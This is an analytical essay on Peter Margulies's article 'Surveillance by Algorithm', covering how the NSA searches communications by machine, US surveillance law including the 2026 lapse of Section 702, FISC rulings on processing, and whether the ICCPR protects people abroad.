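# Peter Margulies's "Surveillance by Algorithm": Human Rights Law and Computerized Searching by the NSA

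## The article and the surveillance it examines

*Surveillance By Algorithm*, by Peter Margulies, is a law review article on what international human rights law requires when a government uses software to search the communications of people in other countries. It deals mainly with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. The Florida Law Review published the article on 1 July 2016 (volume 68, issue 4, starting at page 1045). According to Lawfare's biography of him, Margulies teaches immigration law, national security law and professional responsibility at Roger Williams University School of Law, and wrote *Law's Detour* (2010), a book on justice under the Bush administration. He has also helped represent two Afghan detainees, according to his faculty page at RWU Law.

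The article was written after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists a large set of classified documents about the agency's work in 2013. Human Rights Watch (2014) described them as evidence that the US government was secretly collecting and monitoring potentially billions of communications around the world, though the full extent remained unknown. Meanwhile, ISIS, the armed group that then held parts of Syria and Iraq, had built a following on social media, which gave governments another reason to want software that could sift messages in bulk. In Schrems I (2015), the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Safe Harbor arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. Margulies read the ruling as leaning towards the critics of surveillance.

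Margulies places himself between two camps that disagree about machine searches. A machine search is any examination of communications or records by software, whether or not a person later reads the results. Defenders of what he calls the state-centric view hold that human rights treaties do not bind a state when it acts abroad, and that machine searches do not intrude on privacy. Surveillance critics hold that foreigners abroad deserve the same protection as people at home, and that machine and human access invade privacy equally.

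Margulies disagrees with both camps, though he accepts much of the critics' case. He agrees with them that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), the main UN treaty on those rights, binds a state when it acts abroad. He also agrees that machine searches can do harm by making people less spontaneous and compounding errors in databases such as no-fly lists. He disagrees with them about deference, the room a court leaves a state to judge what a threat requires. He argues that human rights law grants states some deference in responding to a threat like ISIS, and that Schrems I went too far by failing to acknowledge it. In his view, deference also has limits, so a state should tailor its machine searches abroad to compelling purposes, validate them scientifically and submit them to independent review.

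### From the cable to the analyst

An email travels as packets, each carrying part of the text and a header giving its origin and destination. Network equipment picks each packet's path from moment to moment, and the most efficient path may be a long detour. The Century Foundation, a US think tank, gives the example of an email from San Jose to New York that passes through Frankfurt, or leaves a backup copy in Ireland. Foreigners' messages also take detours through the United States, and many of them are stored on the servers of American companies.

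A 2026 note in the Texas Law Review, *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, describes two points at which US agencies collect this traffic. In upstream collection, the NSA takes packets in transit from the main cables of the internet. In downstream collection, the government compels a provider such as Google or Yahoo to hand over data it stores. Basu (2019), in *Extraterritorial Algorithmic Surveillance and the Incapacitation of International Human Rights Law*, describes programs of both kinds from the slides Snowden leaked: BLARNEY used the NSA's relationship with AT&T to reach cables and switches around the world, STORMBREW used choke points on US territory, and PRISM obtained content from nine large internet companies. GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, ran its own cable program, Tempora. Under the law, the government serves a directive on the company, which then produces the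 data, although Basu, like early press reports, describes PRISM as taking content directly from the companies' servers.

The data then goes into storage, and according to Basu no human operator should view it at this stage. Under Section 702, the US law that covers most of what follows, the NSA receives upstream data raw. It applies its minimization procedures, rules for deleting or masking information about Americans, before passing anything to the CIA, the FBI or the National Counterterrorism Center. Downstream data comes through the FBI, which forwards it raw.

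How the agencies search these stores is largely secret because the government redacts many pages of the documents that describe the tools. The Texas note uses web search engines as the closest public comparison. A conventional engine builds an index in advance that lists every document containing each term. When someone enters a term, the engine retrieves the matching documents and ranks them by relevance. Newer engines also use a language model to convert each document and the query into strings of numbers that encode their meaning, then retrieve the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. A query about explosives can then find a message that never uses the word.

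The software processes everything in the index before an analyst reads some of the results, and no person will ever open most of the indexed material. A CIA tool that the note reconstructs from unredacted passages seems to process data as it arrives, before any analyst has asked a question. The dispute between Margulies's two camps therefore covers far more material than the messages that people read.

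### Two legal authorities, and the lapse of one

The rules for an interception depend on who the target is, where the target is and where the agency collects the data. US law distinguishes most sharply between "US persons", roughly citizens and permanent residents, and everyone else. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, the government generally needs an individual order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) to conduct domestic electronic surveillance of a US person or anyone located in the United States. To get the order, it must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one.

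Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, governs collection outside the United States against foreigners abroad. No court approves this collection. The Century Foundation points out that the NSA can, with some exceptions, intercept raw internet traffic at foreign points on the president's authority alone. Limits from Congress and the courts apply only once the agency uses the traffic to "intentionally target a U.S. person". The government interprets that phrase narrowly, excluding bulk collection, storage and even certain kinds of computerized analysis.

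Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, covers collection inside the United States that targets foreigners abroad. Before 2008, a foreign suspect who had never been in the country could gain the protection of an individual court order just because the data passed through American equipment. Under Section 702, the FISC reviews procedures once a year and the agencies choose the targets. An NSA analyst must judge from all the circumstances that the target is a foreigner abroad, and must have specific, factual grounds for expecting to obtain foreign intelligence. If the target seems to be abroad and the analyst cannot establish whether he is a US person, the analyst presumes that he is not. The government estimates that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a round-up on a community news site. The agencies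 also collect the messages that other people, including Americans, send to a target, which officials call incidental collection.

These protections do little for foreigners abroad. According to another piece from The Century Foundation, they have no privacy or free expression rights under US law, and few rules limit what the government does with their information. Presidents have given them some protection by directive. In January 2014, under pressure from Snowden's disclosures, President Obama ordered the agencies to treat all people with dignity regardless of nationality and limited bulk collection to six purposes, including countering espionage and terrorism. Basu thinks that directive was probably symbolic. The later Executive Order 14086 extends many of the safeguards for US persons to people from qualifying countries.

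Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, for the first time since its passage. Congress had given it a short extension to that date, but the House voted down a further one on 11 June, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). Collection continues because a transition clause keeps existing court orders in force until they run out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), which adds that lawmakers and their aides have said the FISC approved a new one-year authorization in March. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that this authorization ends on 17 March 2027. Until then, companies must comply, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse.

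After that date, if Congress does nothing, the government will generally have to seek an individual order and show probable cause for each target. That seems unworkable for anything like 350,000 people. In June, two Republican committee chairs, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, suggested that the intelligence agencies draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Surveillance that now comes before a court once a year would then rest on the president's authority.

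The administration wants the lapsed law renewed, and says Section 702 contributes to more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing (Michigan Public, 2026). In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA wrote to Congress asking for renewal. Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, wanted it renewed before the new Congress sits, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden opposed renewal without major reforms. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. Demand Progress and 26 other groups opposed that plan in a letter announced in *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). The question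 was still open on 18 November, and the 4 December round-up reported no outcome.

The most disputed reform would require a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. It would not help the foreigners Margulies writes about. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* infers that an agency could still search their data without a warrant.

### Directed and autonomous searches

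Basu reports that Margulies, on page 1061 of his article, divides machine searches into directed and autonomous ones. In a directed search, a human chooses the identifiers or terms that the software looks for. In an autonomous search, the software works out which patterns to look for.

The simplest directed search uses a phone number. Murphy (2017), in *Algorithmic surveillance*, describes how an agency can enter the numbers of known suspects to find a person who has been in touch with several of them. An agency can also search for words such as "bomb" or "rocket". The search may cover an enormous amount of data, but a reviewer can read the list of search terms to see what the agency was looking for.

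To illustrate an autonomous search, Basu imagines a traveller in the years when ISIS held territory. He boards a flight to Turkey carrying cash, uses an unregistered mobile number, and has spent some months visiting web pages with the teachings of Islamic preachers. An algorithm might flag him as a likely foreign fighter. Basu adapted the example from an American drug-trafficking case, which matters because a police officer could write such a profile by hand, and running it through a database would then be a directed search. The search is autonomous if the software worked out from many travellers' records that this combination suggested a foreign fighter, and how much weight to give each element.

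Software of this kind often uses an artificial neural network, which takes in numbers that describe a case, such as the amount of cash or the number of visits to a website. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the result through a simple function to another layer of units, which repeats the process. The last layer produces a score. Engineers call the layers between the input and the last layer "hidden". The software sets the weights itself during training by repeatedly comparing its scores with the right answers and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. In a large network, people cannot tell why one traveller scored high and another low simply by reading the weights.

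This kind of training is supervised learning, in which an expert has already labelled the examples, say as people who did or did not go on to join ISIS, and the software learns what separates the groups. In unsupervised learning, the software sorts unlabelled records into clusters or picks out the ones that don't fit any cluster. Basu notes that operators use it when they do not know what to expect. An odd record is not necessarily suspicious, and somebody still has to decide what it means. People also choose the data, the labels and the score that triggers an alarm. Basu's description of autonomous searches as closely resembling human reasoning and discretion therefore seems too strong, at least for the systems of that time.

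The division matters because it affects whether anyone can check a search. Murphy, drawing on Douwe Korff's work, observes that as an algorithm refines its own selectors, they lose their link to the simple ones it began with, and that its workings can become opaque even to its designers. The Texas note calls the usual talk of "black boxes" exaggerated, but acknowledges that people often cannot explain an individual determination. It also describes a kind of search that does not fit neatly into Margulies's division, because an analyst types the query but a language model determines which messages are close enough in meaning to match.

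Outsiders can establish little about which kind of search an agency runs. One example is XKeyscore, an NSA search tool known mainly from Snowden's documents. One slide shows a query named "germansinpakistn", which Basu explains as a way to find people in Pakistan who may be using German-language messaging systems. This is a directed search even though it names no individual, because somebody chose the place and the language. Basu also reports that XKeyscore gives a risk score to each point in a map of communications. His account doesn't establish whether analysts wrote the scoring rules, which would make this a directed search too, or the software learned them from data, which would make it an autonomous one.

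Official sources reveal little about whether XKeyscore uses artificial intelligence or machine learning. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the federal body that reviews counterterrorism programs, studied XKeyscore and delivered a report to the NSA and Congress. According to emptywheel, a national security blog, the board declassified no part of the report under its chairman, Adam Klein. One member, Travis LeBlanc, dissented. He objected that the board had not addressed the questions raised by artificial intelligence and machine learning, and that it had not reviewed the program's effectiveness as it had in three earlier surveillance reports. His objection suggests, but does not confirm, that XKeyscore uses these techniques. The NSA has been more open about its research. *Machine Learning* (2019), an issue of the agency's journal, included an NSA researcher's work on recommender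 systems and discussed digital assistants that would help analysts find data.

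## Whether a machine's search invades privacy

No person will ever open most of the messages that the NSA's software indexes. If privacy means keeping things from other people, the sender of an unopened message seems to have lost no privacy. Holders of the state-centric view argue roughly this, and Margulies sums up their position by comparing a machine search to a dog seeing a person step out of the shower.

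### The dog and the shower

The image works because a dog does not understand nakedness and cannot tell anyone about it. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, applied similar reasoning to intelligence work in a 2005 Washington Post article. He argued that a computer's sifting of messages does not invade privacy because a computer is not a sentient being. He added that the sifting even protects privacy by keeping most private messages away from intelligence officers. Posner had little patience with privacy claims in general, and *Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, by Calo, quotes his remark that privacy is "the terrorist's best friend".

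Matthew Tokson began with much more sympathy for privacy. His article *Automation and the Fourth Amendment* (2011) deals with the third-party doctrine, under which Americans lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. Internet users give almost everything to a service provider, so on a simple reading of the doctrine, almost nothing would stay protected. Tokson argued that users mostly expose their information to the provider's automated equipment, and that this alone does not reduce their privacy. He also examined data on users' behavior and expectations, and found that users distinguish sharply between disclosure to people and disclosure to machines.

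Tokson's argument therefore helps users against the police. If a provider's software can scan an email without any loss of privacy, the user can still claim privacy in that email when an officer asks to read it. The state-centric view applies the same premise to the government's own software, but that situation is different because users choose their email provider and the provider cannot arrest them.

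Bruce Boyden made perhaps the most careful version of the case in *Can a Computer Intercept Your Email?* (2012). He argued that a computer that scans a message without recording its contents does not "intercept" it under the US wiretapping statute, because interception requires at least the potential for a human to become aware of the contents. He thought any harms from automated scanning were not privacy harms and that legislators should address them with other laws.

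Much of what the NSA does fails to meet Boyden's condition about records. A spam filter can scan a message and keep nothing, but an intelligence agency keeps the message and the index it builds from it so that somebody can search them later. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected to the dog comparison on similar grounds in a 2014 Guardian column, arguing that a computer, unlike a dog, can remember the details and pass them on. Most legal scholars still think that a computer cannot intrude on privacy by itself, according to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, the 2026 Texas Law Review note.

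### The critics and the first copy

The critics' claim that machine and human access are equivalent is doubtful as a claim about how people feel. Murphy, a critic of algorithmic surveillance, accepts that many people seem to feel less violated when a computer watches them, and points to the popularity of online services that scan emails and photographs.

The claim is more convincing if it is about power. Once an agency holds a searchable copy of a message, only a rule keeps people from reading it, and the sender cannot tell whether anyone has followed the rule. A US appeals court had a similar worry in *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), which concerned searches of Section 702 data for Americans' communications. According to the Texas note, the judges cited an estimate that downstream collection was bringing in almost 250 million emails a year by 2011. They thought a store of that size,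 open to requests from domestic law enforcement, began to look like a "dragnet".

Murphy's main objection is that the case for algorithmic filtering appears to ignore the intrusive effect of the initial collection. An agency has to collect everybody's messages before it can filter them. Supporters say that filtering reduces intrusion because analysts see only what the filter selects. The European Court of Human Rights accepted something close to this in *Weber and Saravia*, a case about Germany's monitoring of international telephone calls. German law required the authorities to list their search terms in the monitoring order, and an independent commission supervised them. Algorithms also need large and accurate datasets to work well, which gives an agency with better software a reason to collect more. In a shorter piece on the subject, Murphy suggests that generalized collection may be the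 hardest human rights problem for advocates of mass surveillance.

Murphy seems right that the intrusion begins when the agency copies the data, but a later search could still add to it. If collection were the whole intrusion, searching the stored data for the word "rocket" would be no better or worse than using software to score every sender's religious reading. Murphy does not claim that collection is the whole intrusion. She accepts that independently reviewed search terms can limit the additional intrusion, but doubts that the same protection works for complex algorithms whose selection criteria nobody can predict. The critics therefore also need to explain how the software affects people after the agency has their data.

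### Two kinds of harm

Margulies asks how machine access affects people, whether or not anyone reads their messages. He distinguishes two harms. Ontological harm is the loss of spontaneity that surveillance causes. Someone who believes software examines every message may leave out a joke or decide not to look up a banned group. Consequential harm comes from errors that machines compound in databases such as no-fly lists.

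The best-known evidence for the first comes from Jon Penney's *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016). Penney used a list of keywords the Department of Homeland Security had compiled to monitor social media to select 48 English-language Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. He then tracked their monthly views for 32 months, from January 2012 to August 2014. The first Snowden stories appeared in June 2013, near the middle of that period.

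Penney's method, an interrupted time series, fits one trend line to the months before an event and another to the months after. It estimates separately whether views jumped or fell at the break and whether the slope changed. Penney found both a sudden fall, of roughly 20% to 30% depending on the measure, and a lasting worsening of the trend. Comparison groups of less sensitive articles did not show the same pattern. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 complicates the result somewhat, since it probably raised interest in terrorism shortly before the break.

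Penney's data are fairly good evidence that news of surveillance changes what people read, but they cannot show that machine searches do so by themselves. Snowden revealed the automated collection and the analysts' ability to read its results at the same time, and page counts do not record why a reader stayed away. Some readers may have disliked software logging their visits, while others may have expected an analyst to see the record or feared ending up on a list. Only the first reaction is ontological harm from a machine search alone. To separate these reactions, a researcher would have to tell one group of readers that only software would see their activity and another that people would see it too. The data also mix Americans with readers elsewhere, whereas Margulies is writing about people abroad.

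The separation may matter less for a government's decisions than for the theory. People abroad cannot check whether a human is reading their messages, so a promise that only software scans them may not do much to restore their spontaneity.

Consequential harm is easier to document. In 2004 an FBI agent misunderstood a form and ticked the wrong boxes, which put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the no-fly list. Police detained her at San Francisco airport the following January. She sued, and in 2014 a federal judge confirmed the agent's mistake and ordered the government to correct its records. The judge compared such an entry, which spreads through linked government databases, to a bad credit report that never goes away.

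Ibrahim's case fits Margulies's word "compound" well, because a person made the error and computers copied it to places where it did more damage. The case also suggests that any system that shares labels automatically can cause consequential harm, even if no machine does the searching. An autonomous search adds a new source of mistakes that are harder to trace. Ibrahim's lawyers could eventually point to a form with the wrong boxes ticked, but there is no equivalent form behind a neural network's score.

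American courts do not always recognize a false label as a harm. The credit bureau TransUnion wrongly labelled thousands of people as potential terrorists in their credit reports. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court dismissed most of their claims because they could not prove that a third party had seen the reports. According to the legal blog Balkinization (2024), the privacy scholar Ignacio Cofone uses the case to argue that the law overlooks harms without direct, material consequences. Cofone distinguishes between the loss of privacy itself, the wrong done to the person, and consequences such as a damaged reputation. Ontological harm seems to belong to the second category, which the Court's approach in *Ramirez* largely leaves out.

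### An email from Karachi

Suppose a shopkeeper in Karachi emails his cousin about money for a funeral. The NSA collects the email from a cable, and its software indexes the message and gives it a low risk score, but nobody ever opens it.

On the state-centric view, nothing has happened to the shopkeeper's privacy. The critics think he has suffered the same invasion as if an officer had opened the email, and Murphy would date the intrusion to the moment of copying. For Margulies, the answer depends on whether the shopkeeper suffers either of two harms. If he suspects that software examines his mail and writes more guardedly, he suffers ontological harm. If he has never heard of the NSA, he has lost no spontaneity, and the software has made no damaging error. Strictly, this email then causes neither harm, although the program may still inhibit many other people. The critics seem to disagree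 with Margulies mainly because they object to the access itself, while he locates the harm in its effects.

Now suppose the same email gets a high score, perhaps because the cousin's address once appeared in a suspect's contacts. The system automatically adds the shopkeeper to a watchlist, and an airline refuses to let him board. A defender of the state-centric view can say that the listing harmed him and the search did not, much as Boyden assigned such harms to other laws, but the listing happened only because of the search. The critics count the listing as a second injury, after the search itself. Margulies treats it as the standard case of consequential harm and a reason to ask whether anyone tested the software.

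If the score was right and the funeral money was going to ISIS, the watchlist entry was not an error and caused no consequential harm in Margulies's sense, though the search may still have caused ontological harm.

### Where the surveillance court drew the line

The FISC has faced a version of this question about real systems. Before querying Section 702 data, an analyst must have a foreign-intelligence purpose, avoid overly broad terms and record the facts that justify the search. The statute defines a query as the use of terms to retrieve communications, and does not mention software that processes the same data before anyone enters a term.

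In 2023 the NSA asked the court to approve rules that exempt "processing" from the requirements for queries. According to *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), processing means converting data into an intelligible form or organizing it, for example by labelling or indexing, before an analyst runs a query. The full definition, which the Texas note reproduces, also covers actions by which software identifies or curates information. An action does not count as processing if it presents information for human inspection, or if the software makes "affirmative use" of information for investigation, intelligence analysis or prevention, even if no person inspects it.

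The FISC approved the rules. It treated retrieval as the core of a query, and reasoned that privacy concerns arise when an analyst or an algorithm inspects an American's information, or when an agency uses it. On this view, software that only makes raw data searchable does not raise those concerns, because the data goes unused until a later search. One system before the court, still classified, automatically builds smaller datasets from a larger pool. The smaller sets are less likely to contain Americans' information, and analysts must run an ordinary query to see their contents. The court concluded that the system was not making queries. It also found that processing intrudes much less than human review and may increase privacy protection.

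A year later the court considered the CIA tool that seems to process data as it arrives. The official descriptions are vague. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certification 2024-A* names the judge, Anthony Trenga, and quotes the tool's purpose as helping staff to "review large volumes of information efficiently". ODNI (2024) adds that it does so without a query. According to the Texas note, which is more detailed, analysts choose whether to use the tool when they submit a query, and it then returns only information related to their terms. The CIA's rules, unlike the NSA's, contained no exemption for processing, but the court approved the tool because the tool never retrieves anything without an analyst's query.

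The court's line appears to have lasted. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the NSA's querying rules for that year were identical to ones the court had already approved.

The FISC still recognized that automation can cause harm. In 2023 it worried that an algorithm could add an American to a no-fly list without any human involvement, and the exception for affirmative use covers that situation. Margulies gives the same example of consequential harm. But as the Texas note reports the court's reasoning, the court does not account for ontological harm, because it treats data that nobody has retrieved as inert, whatever the people who wrote it may feel about its storage.

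If the Karachi email came under these rules, indexing it would be processing. Scoring it probably would be too, as long as the score remained a label in the database. Adding the sender to a watchlist would be an affirmative use. But the shopkeeper could not rely on the ruling, because the court was protecting US persons under a US statute and the Fourth Amendment, which does not cover foreigners abroad. Margulies asks what a human rights treaty requires for someone like the shopkeeper, a question the court did not have to consider.

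The line between processing and querying is also hard to apply. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes a dropdown menu that let FBI agents narrow their results to particular participants, some of whom might be Americans. Officials did not at first treat this filtering as a separate query, but the Justice Department later decided that they should. The FBI now records and restricts it as if it were several queries. If officials could misclassify a menu that a person operates by hand, they will probably have more trouble classifying software that scores messages on arrival.

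The FISC has since issued an opinion, dated 17 March 2026, that remains classified. The chairman and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to finish its declassification review in time for the Senate's debate, in a letter that appears in the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026). EPIC, which has sued to obtain the opinion, refers to "major compliance problems". The government was still withholding it in late October, according to Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*

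### Human observability

Orin Kerr, a Fourth Amendment scholar, defends a position close to the court's in *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). According to the Texas note, he reads the Supreme Court's cases as tying intrusions on privacy to human observation. In his view, a judge should therefore look at the whole process from query to output and ask when it exposes private information to a person. Kerr excludes searches that use AI from this analysis because of concerns about black boxes.

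The Texas note extends the idea to those searches. Its test is whether an automated system makes protected information observable. Under this test, information that stays inside the system is unobservable, so nobody's privacy suffers. Courts should look more closely once the system releases the information or acts on it, though the search may still be lawful. Information can become observable without a person taking part. Trading firms and content moderators already use systems that affect people without human involvement, and a no-fly entry that software makes on its own is observable because it appears outside the system.

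This improves on the dog analogy because it covers a machine that acts on what it finds. The note is less convincing when it treats the black box as a separate sphere and focuses on what enters or leaves it. A judge who sees only the watchlist entry still cannot tell whether the entry was justified.

The note also expects the rules on queries to keep AI out of the final stages of surveillance, because they require a factual justification before the search, and current systems probably cannot give one without first looking at the data. This barrier looks weak, because an AI agent with an analyst's written lead can draft a purpose and supporting facts before it accesses the database.

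Under the observability test, almost no ontological harm counts. If the shopkeeper stops joking with his cousin because he thinks software scores their emails, he is reacting to what he believes happens inside the system, and no information about him has come out. A defender of the test could answer that his real fear is that information might come out, so strict rules on release would reassure him. They might if he knew the rules and trusted the agency to follow them, but the government redacts much of what it publishes about these tools, and the FISC approved the rules with Americans in mind.

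## What a state owes to people abroad

The law most likely to give the shopkeeper in Karachi a claim against the NSA is the ICCPR, which the United States ratified in 1992. Article 17 bars "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with anyone's privacy or correspondence. Whether the United States owes him that protection depends on Article 2(1), which defines the people to whom a state owes the treaty's rights.

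### "Within its territory"

Under Article 2(1), each party undertakes "to respect and to ensure to all individuals" who are "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction" the rights in the treaty. The United States reads the "and" between "territory" and "subject" literally, so a person must meet both conditions before the treaty protects him. On this reading, the shopkeeper fails the territory condition even if the NSA copied his email from a cable in California, because the clause concerns where the person is, not where the state acts.

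The US government relies on the ordinary meaning of the treaty's words, the drafting history and its own past statements to the Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the treaty. Human Rights Watch (2014) traced the first clear statement back only to March 1995, almost three years after ratification. In 2010 Harold Koh, then the State Department's Legal Adviser, recommended reversing the government's position because he thought it rested on a misreading of the drafting history and that the text did not require it.

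The committee, whose views carry weight but do not bind states, has repeatedly rejected the US reading. Ben Emmerson, then the UN special rapporteur on counterterrorism, went further in a 2014 report that The Intercept (2014) quotes. He concluded that states owe the same privacy protection to nationals and foreigners, inside and outside their jurisdiction. The United States has mostly held its position without open confrontation. In 2013 Brazil and Germany, angry that the NSA had spied on their leaders, sponsored a General Assembly resolution on privacy in the digital age. Milanovic (2015) recounts in *Human Rights Treaties and Foreign Surveillance* that the United States joined the consensus, but its representative described the text as consistent with longstanding US views on Article 2. This let the United States endorse a right to digital privacy while denying that the ICCPR gave the right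 to anyone abroad.

According to Basu, Margulies answers the US reading with a grammatical argument on page 1084 of his article. One can "ensure" a right *to* somebody but not "respect" a right *to* somebody, so the phrase about individuals within the state's territory should go with "ensure" alone. On this reading, Article 2(1) commits the state to respect the rights in the treaty with no territorial limit, and to ensure them to people within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction.

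Margulies also relies on the rule that each word in a treaty should add meaning. A state that ensures a right must already be respecting it, so "respect" would be redundant if both verbs covered only people at home, as the United States holds. On Margulies's reading, "respect" adds a duty towards everyone else. Basu's summary is confusing here because it seems to say that Margulies's own reading makes "respect" redundant, while the treaty's wording suggests the opposite.

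The redundancy argument is not very strong, since lawyers often use words in pairs, and the drafters may have used both verbs only to stress that a state must refrain from abuses at home and also prevent them. The grammatical argument is better, and the drafting record may help Margulies most, because he found that the US representative at the negotiations read the clause the same way in 1950. That makes it harder for the United States to cite the drafting history in its own favor.

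According to Basu, Milanovic endorses a related division. A state must not violate anyone's rights anywhere, but it has to protect people from others only where it has overall effective control. This makes practical sense because the United States cannot protect the shopkeeper from a blackmailer in Karachi, but the NSA can always choose not to intercept his email. Interception is the state's own act, so the duty not to violate rights is enough to cover it.

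Milanovic also points out that surveillance can be "foreign" because the target works for a foreign government, holds a foreign nationality or is located abroad. Of these, Article 2(1) mentions only location. Under the US reading, the treaty therefore protects a Pakistani student in Ohio but not an American tourist in Karachi. US surveillance law gives the tourist considerable protection because she is American, so the treaty argument does not justify the distinction American agencies draw.

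A duty to respect rights everywhere could be very broad, so some scholars want to limit it based on control. In a 2014 Fordham Law Review article, Margulies had suggested a test of whether a state has "virtual control" over a person's communications, even if it controls neither the person nor the place. Basu reports a similar proposal from Francesca Bignami and Giorgio Resta, based on virtual control of information infrastructure. The NSA would meet either test when it copies an email from a cable.

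### Why Margulies allows deference

Even if the treaty covers the shopkeeper, the NSA does not necessarily have to treat him like a New Yorker. Article 17 forbids only arbitrary or unlawful interference, and Basu explains that lawyers generally consider an intrusion arbitrary if it is out of proportion to its purpose. Margulies would have courts give the state some leeway when they judge proportionality.

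He bases this on the margin of appreciation, a doctrine of the European Court of Human Rights. Its standard source is *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), in which the court upheld Britain's seizure of a schoolbook that British authorities considered obscene. The court reasoned that national authorities were better placed than international judges to decide what public morals required. Applied to surveillance, the argument would be that a government has seen intelligence that the judges mostly have not.

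The article's abstract gives two more specific reasons: the threat from groups like ISIS and the UN Security Council resolutions that urge states to deny terrorists safe havens. Basu adds a third from page 1085, where Margulies, citing the legal scholar David Pozen, argues that surveillance may also protect privacy by shielding innocent people from intrusion by foreign governments and armed groups.

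The Security Council resolutions give surveillance abroad a purpose that international law recognizes. Resolution 1373, adopted weeks after the September 11 attacks, requires every state to deny safe haven to people who plan or finance terrorism, which a state can hardly do without identifying them. But the resolution does not specify how much ordinary correspondence a state may collect to do so. Resolution 2178 (2014), on foreign fighters, adds that counterterrorism measures must comply with human rights law. The resolutions therefore strengthen the case for watching suspects more than the case for bulk collection.

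Borrowing the margin of appreciation also poses a problem. The doctrine belongs to the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 8 lists the grounds on which a state may interfere with privacy, including national security. Article 17 of the ICCPR has no such list. In a 2011 comment on freedom of expression, the ICCPR's Human Rights Committee expressly refused to measure that right by a margin of appreciation. That comment did not address privacy, and a state can still argue for deference under Article 17, but Margulies's standard looks more like a proposal for the ICCPR than an account of how the Committee applies it.

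### Schrems I and the missing deference

Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained to the Irish data protection regulator in 2013 about Facebook's transfers of his data to the United States. The case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which applied the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, not the ICCPR. Kerry (2021) explains in *The oracle at Luxembourg* that the court faulted the European Commission for approving Safe Harbor without assessing how American surveillance might affect the data. Cox emphasized in *Case Watch* that the court did not rule US law incompatible with EU rights.

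The judges did, however, say that a law giving public authorities generalized access to the content of communications compromises the "essence" of the right to private life. The Charter allows a government to limit a right proportionately, but never to destroy its essence. A court that finds such a violation need not weigh the measure against a terrorist threat. This probably helps explain why Margulies thought the ruling went too far, since a state can't ask a court to defer to its assessment of the threat if the court doesn't weigh the threat at all. The judges also treated access by the authorities as an interference in itself, which is hard to reconcile with the state-centric view of machine searches.

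Six days after the Schrems ruling, Margulies (2015) accepted in *Schrems and the FAA's "Foreign Affairs" Prong* that it pointed to a need for reform. He complained, though, that EU officials and American privacy advocates had sometimes urged reforms without fully weighing the costs and benefits. Timothy Edgar, a former US intelligence official who debated the case with him, thought European data had more protection in the United States than in Europe, because the FISC oversees collection inside the United States. According to Just Security's *Safe Harbor and Reforming Section 702*, both men argued that Section 702 was less bad than Europeans seemed to think.

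The "foreign affairs" prong in the title of Margulies's post is part of Section 702's definition of foreign intelligence. It covers information about a foreign power or territory that relates to the conduct of US foreign affairs, which might include another government's position in trade talks. This is awkward for his case for deference, because ISIS and the Security Council resolutions are reasons to defer to a state that is looking for terrorists, not to one that wants an advantage in negotiations. ISIS has also lost the territory it held in 2016. If deference depends on the threat, courts should presumably defer less as the threat recedes, unless the government can point to another that is similarly serious.

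### Who gets to do the balancing

Basu objects to the margin of appreciation altogether. He draws on Eyal Benvenisti, who argued that the doctrine defeats the purpose of international human rights law when it leaves a question to national institutions, because that law is partly meant to protect people who have no say in those institutions. Benvenisti was thinking of domestic minorities, and Basu extends the argument to foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections and have little access to American courts.

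He also thinks balancing tends to fail in practice. Governments invoke national security in what he calls a "ritual incantation," and courts accept it even where a less intrusive measure would do. He cites a New America study as evidence that the security benefits are exaggerated. It found that NSA surveillance of all kinds played an initiating role in 7.5% of the terrorism cases it examined, and bulk metadata collection in at most 1.8%. He also points to *Klayman v. Obama* (2013), in which a federal judge found that the government had not cited any case in which bulk metadata collection had stopped an imminent attack.

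This evidence does not bear directly on Margulies's argument. *Klayman* concerned Americans' telephone records, and the study's lowest figure concerns metadata, whereas the dispute about people abroad largely concerns the content of their messages. A share of 7.5% might also be worthwhile if the cases were serious. The government's claim about the president's daily briefing is no better a measure, since a briefing can cover many subjects other than terrorism. Basu's evidence does support the more modest conclusion that a court should ask what a particular program has achieved before deferring to the state that runs it.

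Basu also doubts that reciprocity would restrain governments where courts do not. Citing the political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on repeated games, he notes that states sometimes cooperate because each fears that the others will retaliate. But most countries cannot retaliate against the NSA in kind. He warns that if each country's agencies may lawfully spy on everyone else's citizens, everybody's rights end up violated.

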